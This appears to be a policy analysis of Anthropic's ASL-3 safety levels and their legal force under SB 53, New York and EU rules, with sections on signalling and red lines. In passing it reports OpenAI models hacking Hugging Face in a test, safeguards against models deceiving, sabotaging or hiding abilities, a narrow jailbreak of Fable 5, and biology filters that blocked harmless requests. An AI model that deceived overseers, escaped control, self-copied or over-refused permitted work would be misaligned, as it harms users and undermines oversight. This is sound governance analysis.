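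The company has to define what counts as "acceptable" risk. According to a Lexis+ summary, an early 2025 draft asked companies to set the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. The final version calls for measurable tiers. A template that METR (2025) based mainly on the safety chapter has a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". A company can complete that section only if it has defined a tier that its models have not reached. Anthropic once made a similar promise to define ASL-4 before its models reached it.

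The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also says that companies will often need to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 under a similar rule, which required the company to justify using weaker protections. But because no single company controls the state of the art, a signatory that weakened its own definition of a tier could fall short of the Code even if it announced the change.

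The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation in California.

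| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers, from January 2027 | No, but the duties behind it are |
| Who sets the thresholds? | The developer | The developer | The developer, using measurable tiers |
| What happens when the developer changes its framework? | It publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | Same | The framework must remain state-of-the-art |
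| What happens if it breaks its framework? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The Commission can investigate under the AI Act |

GovAI concluded that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Legislators and the drafters of the Code copied the practice of publishing a framework with thresholds and safeguards, but not the companies' names for the levels.

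### How a private label acquires legal force

Suppose a company's framework says that any "Level 3" model must run behind classifiers that block dangerous answers. California's SB 53 does not mention Level 3, but if the company classifies a model as Level 3 and releases it without the classifiers, it has broken its framework, and the state can seek a penalty. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it said that developers would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties".

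A dispute over OpenAI's High label soon showed how this could work. In early 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold.

Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with High cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had said in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only in narrower circumstances.

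Before SB 53, this dispute would have been about whether OpenAI kept its word. Now a penalty could depend on the meaning of a label that OpenAI invented and could interpret in its own favour. Only the attorney general can bring a case, so a watchdog that disagrees with OpenAI's interpretation cannot challenge it in court.

The dispute also shows a drawback of giving legal force to precautionary labels. OpenAI used High without being sure that the model met the threshold, and critics then accused it of breaking the law because of the duties attached to that label. It would have avoided the accusation if it had concluded that the model was below the threshold, so a company in the same position might hesitate to apply a label as a precaution. A framework can make this less likely by requiring the stronger label whenever the company cannot rule out the danger, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

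The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test. According to Fortune (2026), experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. In August, a group of state attorneys general warned the company that they intended to take "decisive action". Their letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), quotes a description of the test in which the agent ran without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity, an accusation readers can understand without knowing what OpenAI's High level means.

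### What happens when the company redefines the label?

SB 53 lets a company change its framework without permission. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Imagine that a company's framework requires Level 3 classifiers to check "all conversations", and that on 1 March it stops checking those of its contractors. The legal result depends on what it does with the text:

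- If it leaves the framework alone, it has broken its own rules and may have to pay up to $1 million.
- If it amends the framework the same day to exclude contractors, it can comply with the law by publishing the new text and its reasons by 31 March.
- If it says that "all conversations" had only ever meant customers' conversations, the attorney general has to decide whether to challenge that reading in court.

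In all three cases, the contractors' conversations go unchecked and the model is still at Level 3. An amendment can turn a violation into compliance without making anyone safer, and the public may not hear about the change for up to a month.

SB 53 would have made little difference to Anthropic's most awkward revision of ASL-3, its May 2025 exclusion of employees with access to the weights. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons, which is all the law would have required. The law might have helped more in October 2024, when Anthropic stopped treating help with cyberattacks as a trigger for ASL-3 and left this out of its changelog. If that change was material, Anthropic would have had to justify it publicly.

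Under SB 53, a company can still abandon its commitments, but it has to do so openly. Anthropic described this accurately in December 2025, when it wrote that the law ensured companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

The law may also discourage precise promises. A court can recognise when a company has broken a promise to check every conversation, so a company that promises only "appropriate monitoring" takes much less legal risk while still having a framework. The EU's requirement for state-of-the-art measures offers some protection against this, and New York's new office could ask for more detail. California relies more on companies' willingness to commit themselves.

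### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, not its RSP, to comply with SB 53. It published the framework in December 2025 to address SB 53 and other legal requirements, and said that the RSP would remain its voluntary policy. The two documents were still separate in July 2026. Anthropic's summaries of the framework describe a "tiered system" for evaluating models' capabilities but do not mention ASLs.

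The current RSP also uses a different definition of catastrophe. In a footnote, Anthropic says the term generally refers to the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and that it is not adopting any statutory definition. It says it addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 elsewhere. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but probably fall well short of the RSP's.

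The documents also cover different risks. The table compares the main risks in each with those in Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal law.

| Risk | RSP, July 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework | Proposal to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
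| Sabotage by AI or loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No |

Keeping the RSP separate from the compliance framework lets Anthropic recommend more than the law requires, and means it doesn't have to rewrite the policy whenever a state passes a new definition. But it also weakens the link between ASL-3 and the law. If Anthropic broke its RSP promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections, California would first have to show that the compliance framework contained the same commitment, or that the RSP also counts as a framework under SB 53. The second argument is possible because the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic could reply that its RSP is voluntary and uses "catastrophic risk" differently.

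ASL-3 may bind Anthropic more as a public claim about a model than as a promise in its policy, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. If Anthropic announced that a model was under ASL-3 while the classifiers were switched off, the attorney general could argue that the announcement was materially misleading, even if the compliance framework never mentioned ASL-3. Anthropic would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

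OpenAI made a similar separation when it introduced its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the Preparedness Framework, three months after the Midas Project's complaint. At both companies, the names the public knows may differ from those to which the legal duties more clearly apply.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used national security export controls. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed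 the department had sent the letter containing the order.

The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5 that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed found only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

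Anthropic did not mention ASL-3 in its defence, although the distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks is central to that standard. Cyberattacks do not trigger ASL-3, so officials could not have learned from the label whether a model's cyber safeguards were adequate.

The two sides also seem to have defined "adequate" differently. Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and to catch attackers quickly, and it accepted that narrow jailbreaks would remain. Anthropic says the government treated one narrow jailbreak as enough reason to act, and argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The government had helped test the safeguards, but the two sides evidently had not agreed on a pass mark. A shared safety level for cyberattacks could have provided one if they had settled its requirements before the launch.

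Anthropic's statement describes an order from the executive branch and a jailbreak that someone had shared with the government. It does not mention legislators or the company's Risk Reports, so it does not support the idea that lawmakers used the company's own risk disclosures to argue for the restrictions. Because the government gave no detailed reasons, outsiders cannot rule out that officials had also read those reports.

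Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. In an October article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare argued that the government's interventions amounted to licensing in practice. Quartz noted that President Trump had earlier signed an executive order that called only for voluntary government access to models before release. Under this system, a developer could meet every condition in its own framework and still not know whether the government would let it keep a model on the market.

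### The White House accord and "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

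These steps concern how companies supervise themselves, and none of them depends on a model's safety level, though the standards could. If the standards include a check on whether a company follows its own framework, an auditor of Anthropic may have to decide what ASL-3 requires. If they set the same controls for all six companies, auditors will need the companies' labels less.

An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The new name covers all AI, from a simple chatbot to the most capable model, so it does not give agencies a way to say how dangerous a model is. Readers may also wrongly assume that a federal rule on "Super Intelligence" applies only to machines far more capable than people.

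### What did Anthropic ask Congress for?

In June 2026, Anthropic published a plan for regulating the most capable models, addressed mainly to the federal government. It did not propose its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as a legal standard or mention them anywhere in the plan (Anthropic, 2026).

The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the two state laws. Anthropic suggested that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on capabilities, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

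Each company would publish a safety framework and certify every year that it had followed it. It would issue a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models. The evaluator would publish its own review and say whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk. Anthropic recommended following SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, although it does not use that definition in its RSP.

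Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases, and proposed several ways to do so. In one, an agency could act if a company had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if the company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To limit the agency's power, lawmakers could require it to go to court first or bar it from relying on its own risk assessment.

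The reports and reviews in this plan serve the purpose Anthropic had once hoped its levels would serve. By December 2025 Anthropic was telling legislators not to "lock in specific technical approaches", which a fixed list of ASL-3 controls would have done. A written assessment can also cover more kinds of risk than a label. It takes much longer to read, but an agency that can block a product should have more than a label to go on.

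Companies' proposals also deserve some suspicion. In August 2026, OpenAI said that California should go further than SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help OpenAI protect its lead by hindering competitors. Anthropic's plan would spare smaller developers through revenue and spending thresholds, but an established company can still afford evaluators and reports more easily than a rival that has just crossed those thresholds.

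In its plan, Anthropic suggests that the agency hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards", as one safeguard against abuse. The agency would still have to decide when an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model are equally capable in biology or hacking, a problem that a common scale was meant to solve. It could not simply match Anthropic's ASL-3 to OpenAI's High, because the two labels describe different things. Anthropic also asks the government to develop its own tests of models' cyber capabilities and to issue guidance as models cross thresholds, which would give the agency a common measure for one of the four risks.

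## Are the levels a costly commitment or branding?

ASL-3 probably led Anthropic to build stronger defences against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have. But the best evidence for this comes from its own staff, and the company has not pointed to a release that the levels delayed. Since November 2025, Anthropic has also given every new Claude model ASL-3 safeguards or ones it treats as equivalent, so readers can no longer use the label to tell new models apart.

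### Costly signals and cheap talk

A statement such as "We take safety seriously" is cheap talk, because a company could make it just as easily whether or not it was true. A costly signal is harder to send insincerely. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as pledges or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. The brief is mainly about governments, but CSET also applied the idea to companies that release language models.

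An expensive signal shows sincerity only if faking it would cost a company more than the company would gain. Suppose a false claim to have ASL-3 safeguards would bring a company $10 million in extra business, and exposure would cost it $50 million. If outsiders have a one in ten chance of finding out, the expected cost is $5 million, so lying is profitable. If the chance is three in ten, the expected cost rises to $15 million, which is more than the company would gain. The same announcement is therefore more credible when outsiders can check it.

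*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. ASL-3 is fairly easy to fake, because outsiders can see few of the safeguards. For example, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for almost a year, and Anthropic disclosed this itself. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to deceive anyone, but a company that wanted to could have kept such a gap secret.

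Evidence that Anthropic spent heavily, delayed a model or lost customers to meet the levels would suggest that they are more than branding. The strongest evidence would be a decision that Anthropic would not have made without the levels, because a company may spend money on safeguards that it wanted anyway.

### What did ASL-3 change inside Anthropic?

Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, gave the most detailed inside account that February. He believed that without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak for the uses it worried about most. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required strong protection.

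Karnofsky gave even more credit to the policy's effect on coordination. A classifier that works in a research paper doesn't protect anyone until many other people have done their work. Engineers have to build it into the live product and keep it running cheaply as both the classifier and the product change. Other staff handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests it blocks, and decide who gets an exemption. Cloud companies that also sell Claude have to run the same filters. These people have different managers and priorities, and some doubt that the danger is serious. Karnofsky thought that without a declared company goal, protection would probably have been weak, because so many things had to go right.

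The public report on the ASL-3 safeguards had a similar effect. When staff considered loosening a filter or granting an exemption, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This gave people a reason to hesitate, though it did not stop every change.

Karnofsky was less enthusiastic about the effect on security. He welcomed the expansion of Anthropic's security work that the push for ASL-3 brought about, but worried that the company had focused on preventing the theft of model weights and neglected duller improvements that would protect it against many kinds of attack. He was also unsure whether the jailbreak defences had deserved all the attention they received. A commitment can therefore change what a company does without directing its effort to where it is most useful.

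Anthropic made the same claim about jailbreaks when it published version 3.0, saying it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 deployment standard. This adds little independent support, since Karnofsky led the work on that version. Anthropic and Karnofsky also had a reason to credit the old policy with motivating staff, because the new one relies on public goals to motivate them.

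Still, Karnofsky's account is better evidence than a press release, because he criticised the policy he had helped to create and admitted that staff had disagreed about what "ASL-3 security" meant. His account would also explain why, as outsiders can see, Anthropic installed an elaborate system of classifiers for a narrow set of dangers but left most other harmful requests to the model's ordinary training. A company that wanted only to look safe might have spread its effort over more visible problems.

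It is harder to show that the *name* made a difference. OpenAI installed safeguards for biological risks under its High label, so a company can make a similar commitment without numbered levels. A short name may have helped Anthropic's staff talk about a shared goal, but "ASL-3 security" also hid their disagreement about what the goal was.

### What have the safeguards cost?

Anthropic must pay for the computing power the classifiers use and the staff who maintain them. In February 2026, it said it had implemented ASL-3 at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but did not give a figure.

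That wording reflects a conflict between two of Anthropic's aims. It wants to persuade rivals that ASL-3 is affordable and sceptics that it would put safety ahead of profit. Jared Kaplan told Perrigo in 2025 that if the company could constrain itself without taking an economic hit, this could improve safety practices across the industry. Competitors are more likely to copy cheap safeguards, but these are weaker evidence that Anthropic would sacrifice profit for safety.

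The clearest burden on customers came with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions to the model at launch. When a question triggered a filter, the system passed it to an older, less capable Claude model. Users reported that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task, and the blocking became a running joke.

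In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier follows. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of questions passed to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had evidently been willing to annoy paying customers for the two months before the change.

However, these filters went beyond the original ASL-3 safeguards, so ASL-3 does not explain the whole cost. They also brought in money, because Anthropic could not have justified selling the model to everyone without them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable's stronger safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users.

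Delaying or withholding a product would be a more convincing sacrifice. Anthropic did withhold one in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. But Anthropic said the decision did not stem from the RSP, so while it reflects the company's judgement, it doesn't show whether the levels constrain the company.

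When Anthropic reviewed the policy's successes in February 2026, it listed better classifiers and similar policies at other companies, but no delayed or cancelled release. This may be because the policy worked as intended. Kaplan argued that the threat of being unable to release a model gave Anthropic a commercial reason to finish its safeguards in time, and if it always does, there will be no delays. But a company that never intended to delay a release would have the same record.

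### The case that the levels are branding

Critics' first objection is that Anthropic judges its own compliance. When Claude Opus 4 launched, before state laws added fines, no one else judged it, and Anthropic risked little but its reputation. GovAI found that the 2026 policy still relies heavily on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports, which GovAI compared to a student grading their own homework.

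Other critics think the safety message mainly serves Anthropic's business. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic has combined defence work, cybersecurity and policy advocacy to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. The centre says the company used its red lines on military use to gain a reputation for responsibility while moving early and deeply into national security work. The argument is about Anthropic's whole public image, but it easily applies to ASL-3.

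A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, discusses a critic who contrasts Anthropic's safety branding with its record. The critic accuses Anthropic's leaders of repeatedly giving early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI, then releasing models that did. The critic advises employees to treat Anthropic like any other company racing to build more capable AI. Anthropic's repeated changes to ASL-3 make this complaint more plausible, although some made the policy stricter.

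Warnings can also work as advertisements. Constantin reported that Anthropic said Fable 5 could beat experts at some biology tasks and could give a would-be bioweapon maker help that was unavailable elsewhere. A drug company might read the same claim as a reason to buy the model. That benefit to Anthropic does not show that the warning is false or insincere. The company's later actions are better evidence. After the warning, it blocked most of the abilities that a biologist would have paid for, although vetted organisations could apply for a less restricted version.

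Anthropic's main reply is that the policy changed what other companies do. The company points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, that some companies have installed comparable classifiers for bioweapons, and that governments have begun to require such frameworks. This is a good argument that the policy was useful, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would keep an expensive promise, because competitors can copy a policy for publicity too.

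Anthropic has also accepted some outside scrutiny. Under the current policy, a third party checks every year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Outside reviews of its Risk Reports are compulsory only when a model is extremely capable and the company has cut a significant amount from the public version. Karnofsky defended this limit by saying that good reviewers are hard to find. They would see highly sensitive information, and Anthropic would have little recourse if they criticised it unfairly. Many suitable non-profits might also have a conflict of interest, because Anthropic's employees could become major donors to them. These difficulties are real, but GovAI thought the company could do more to help independent reviewers get started, for example by committing to work with them.

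For ASL-3 to work as a brand, customers would have to recognise it. A survey could ask business customers what the term means and whether it would affect their choice of model. Without such figures, the idea that the label helps Anthropic sell models is a guess. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website with a summary of each model, provides some evidence against this idea. The main description of the safeguards for several recent models there does not mention ASL-3, and a company that thought the name was valuable would probably use it more consistently.

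### The pressure not to declare a higher level

Under the policy in force until February 2026, a finding that a model had crossed a higher threshold could force Anthropic to pause until it had stronger safeguards. This gave the people who assessed the model a reason not to reach that finding.

A company that considers only its own interests has less reason to declare a higher safety level when doing so costs more. Suppose that failing to recognise a dangerous model would eventually cost the company 100 units of money and reputation. If the next level's safeguards cost 5 units, the company does better to declare the level once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If the next level requires a pause that costs 80 units, the company would wait until it was 80% sure. This calculation leaves out harm to the public that the company never has to pay for,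 so the company may wait far too long.

Anthropic had prepared the ASL-3 safeguards in advance, so it lost little by admitting that it could not rule out the danger. Meeting ASL-4, which included protection against state-backed thieves, would have required a much greater sacrifice. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this within two years without pausing development, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions with a similar effect. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds in that time.

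He described an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. His testimony is unusually valuable because it is unflattering to the company, though it also supported his case for replacing the policy, so he had some reason to emphasise the pressure. GovAI accepted that the old rules created a perverse incentive and noted that this could lead to a misleading picture of the risk.

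Anthropic's decisions in the months before the change fit this account. In November 2025, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 did not need ASL-4, but warned that for biological risks a clear answer might "soon be difficult or impossible". Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' published safety documents, called the choice to stay at ASL-3 "a non-trivial decision" in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored so high on most of the automated tests for AI research that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that it had reached the next threshold, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its researchers, and none thought the model could replace such a person within three months. The company decided that the model was below the threshold but met the threshold's requirements anyway, as a precaution.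 The requirements were ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a report on the risk of sabotage, which it was about to publish.

Anthropic was therefore cautious when caution placed little burden on it, and later that month it abandoned the levels at which the burden would have been much heavier. This does not show that anyone misjudged a model. People who used Opus 4.5 in a biology trial still made errors serious enough to ruin their plans, and the researchers surveyed knew the work they were asked about. But those researchers also worked for the company that would have had to bear the consequences of a different answer.

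The February 2026 policy removed the pause, so staff can now report a dangerous ability at less cost to the company. But a higher level was a costly signal because it could lead to a pause. GovAI argued that an actual pause would have been credible evidence that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have led others to act. It did not expect the same reaction to a report in which the company admits an unacceptable risk but explains why it will release the model anyway.

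Karnofsky disagreed about how people would respond to a pause. He expected to spend a long time unable to show either that a model was safe or that it was dangerous. He thought that if Anthropic stopped work during that period, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its competitors would keep going. He may be right about the politics, but then ASL-4 could not have been a convincing alarm unless outsiders already had good evidence of danger.

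The threat had never been absolute either. An escape clause allowed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and the second version of the policy extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Many people nonetheless believed the commitment was binding, and GovAI faulted Anthropic for not correcting them. Some lost trust in the company when it dropped the pause, so backing down hurt its reputation, as it would for a costly signal. The old promise was also not easy to discard, since Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for the change, but neither this difficulty nor the harm to Anthropic's reputation was enough to preserve it.

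Removing the pause has not ended disputes over thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's close decisions as a matter of "vibes", though he thinks most are good. He agrees that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for new kinds of biological weapons. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the previous model tested, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz wants to know what score would have been high enough.

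He objected to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. One test for that threshold is whether the speed of AI progress has doubled. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Faster research may not speed up progress by the same factor, so the estimate does not prove him right. But under the rule Anthropic had applied to Opus 4, a range that includes 2 would have been hard to dismiss.

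### How much does the label still tell a reader?

Anthropic's Transparency Hub covers 20 models released between May 2025 and October 2026. The table sorts them by how the company describes their safeguards.

| Released | ASL-2 | ASL-3 by name | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | |
| August to October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | |
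| April to June 2026 | | | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 |
| July to October 2026 | | Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |
| Total | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Anthropic describes the protections on two of the eight models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, as "equal to or stronger than" the historical ASL-3 ones. It describes the other six mainly by CB-1, its current name for the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It released four of those six "under CB-1 capabilities", which returns to the older practice of labelling a model by what it can do. Since models at CB-1 must have at least ASL-3 protections, it is reasonable to count all eight as ASL-3. The label then applies to 18 of the 20 models.

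Entropy, a measure from information theory, gives the average amount that a reader learns from a label. If each label *i* applies to a share *pᵢ* of models, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If half of all models were ASL-2 and half were ASL-3, the label would carry exactly 1 bit. With the actual shares, the result is:

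H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

The label therefore carries less than half as much information as it would with an even split, and most of that comes from the rare ASL-2 models. Learning that a model is ASL-2 gives a reader about 3.3 bits, while learning that it is ASL-3 gives only about 0.15, because the reader would have guessed ASL-3 anyway.

The label also became less informative over time, which the average does not show. Of the first five models, three were under ASL-3 and two under ASL-2, so the label carried 0.97 bits of information. All of the next 15 had ASL-3 or its equivalent, so for them the label carried no information.

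Entropy is a limited measure because it weights every distinction equally and covers only differences among Claude models. Someone choosing between Claude and a model with no protection against bioweapons could still learn something useful from "ASL-3", if they trusted Anthropic to apply it properly. A higher entropy also doesn't always mean a better label. Counting the eight models with other wording as a separate category would raise the entropy to 1.36 bits, but much of the increase would reflect Anthropic's choice of words. For example, Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, but only Opus 5 has "ASL-3" in its main description.

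The label also leaves out differences in the safeguards it is supposed to describe. Anthropic says it released both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with ASL-3 protections. But Fable 5.1 has extra filters that restrict biology research with dangerous uses, while Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted users with fewer restrictions. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also share the label, although only Opus 5.5 has the broader biology filters. Customers and regulators have to read a model's description to find out what it will refuse or allow.

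## Is a single bright line clearer and easier to verify?

A bright line, or red line, is a single limit, such as "no AI system may copy itself without permission". It is usually easier to state than a series of levels. But it is easier to verify only if it is based on something people can measure, such as computing power, and the easiest things to measure are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

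### The campaigns for red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued a statement proposing red lines for AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. They proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. They also wanted no system to be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about these dangers.

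The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The signatories left the choice of lines to governments, though the organisers suggested some, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still urging countries at the UN Security Council to adopt shared standards for frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

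A red line appeals mainly because people can understand it without reading a company's policy. It also applies to every company, and none can satisfy it by redefining a level. The House committee members who questioned Jack Clark in June 2025 asked about red lines, not ASLs.

The campaigns want several lines, and some of them are matters of degree. The Beijing statement's limit on weapons depends on whether AI would "substantially increase" people's abilities, which is as vague as "significantly help" in Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3. Two governments could agree never to allow such a model and still disagree about whether a company had built one. The signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so they expected to need measurable limits too.

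### Limits of kind and limits of degree

Schelling, whose work on focal points explains how people converge on a shared choice, also asked which limits hold in war. Both sides in Europe had poison gas during the Second World War but did not use it on the battlefield. Many partial rules were possible, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Without negotiating, neither side could expect the other to settle on the same partial rule, but "no gas" was simple enough for both to recognise.

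Schelling made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. A very small one might do no more damage than a large load of ordinary explosives, but everyone would notice that somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Once both sides were using small ones, no particular size would stand out as the place to stop. He therefore expected limits that differ in kind to hold better than limits of degree.

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons prohibits a kind of action, whereas a cap on computing power and the threshold for ASL-3 are limits of degree. A company that wants to exceed the computing cap by 10% can reasonably argue that nothing special happens at that point.

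His argument explains why people might agree on a limit, but it is less helpful for detecting violations. Soldiers know when the enemy has used gas, but a company can train a forbidden model in a data centre without any outsider noticing.

### Three properties of a good limit

People often call a limit "clear" when they mean one of three things. It may be easy to state, so that a legislator can repeat it correctly. It may be easy to measure, so that two inspectors would get the same answer. Or it may be well matched to the danger, so that the models that exceed it are the ones that need stricter treatment.

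| Limit | Easy to state? | Easy to measure? | Well matched to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3's trigger: serious help to novices with certain weapons | Partly, because "serious" needs explaining | No | Yes, for those weapons |
| A ban on AI copying itself without permission | Yes | Partly, because one case proves a violation but tests cannot prove safety | Yes, for that behaviour |
| A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Yes, for someone with the company's records | Poorly |
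| A score of 170 on a capability index | Yes, though few people would know what 170 means | Partly, because scores have margins of error | Partly, because the score covers general ability |

None of the four does well on all three. ASL-3's trigger describes a danger people care about, but the best available tests could not establish whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed it.

The ban on copying is easy to enforce after the fact, since a single record of a model copying itself without permission proves a violation. It is much harder to show beforehand that a model will comply. Suppose testers run 3,000 trials and the model never copies itself. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, there could still be up to about 1,000 violations a day. This estimate also assumes the model behaves the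 same way in tests as in ordinary use.

A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI publishes a widely used one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gives a range for each score. It estimated Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the law drew a line at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether the model was above or below it.

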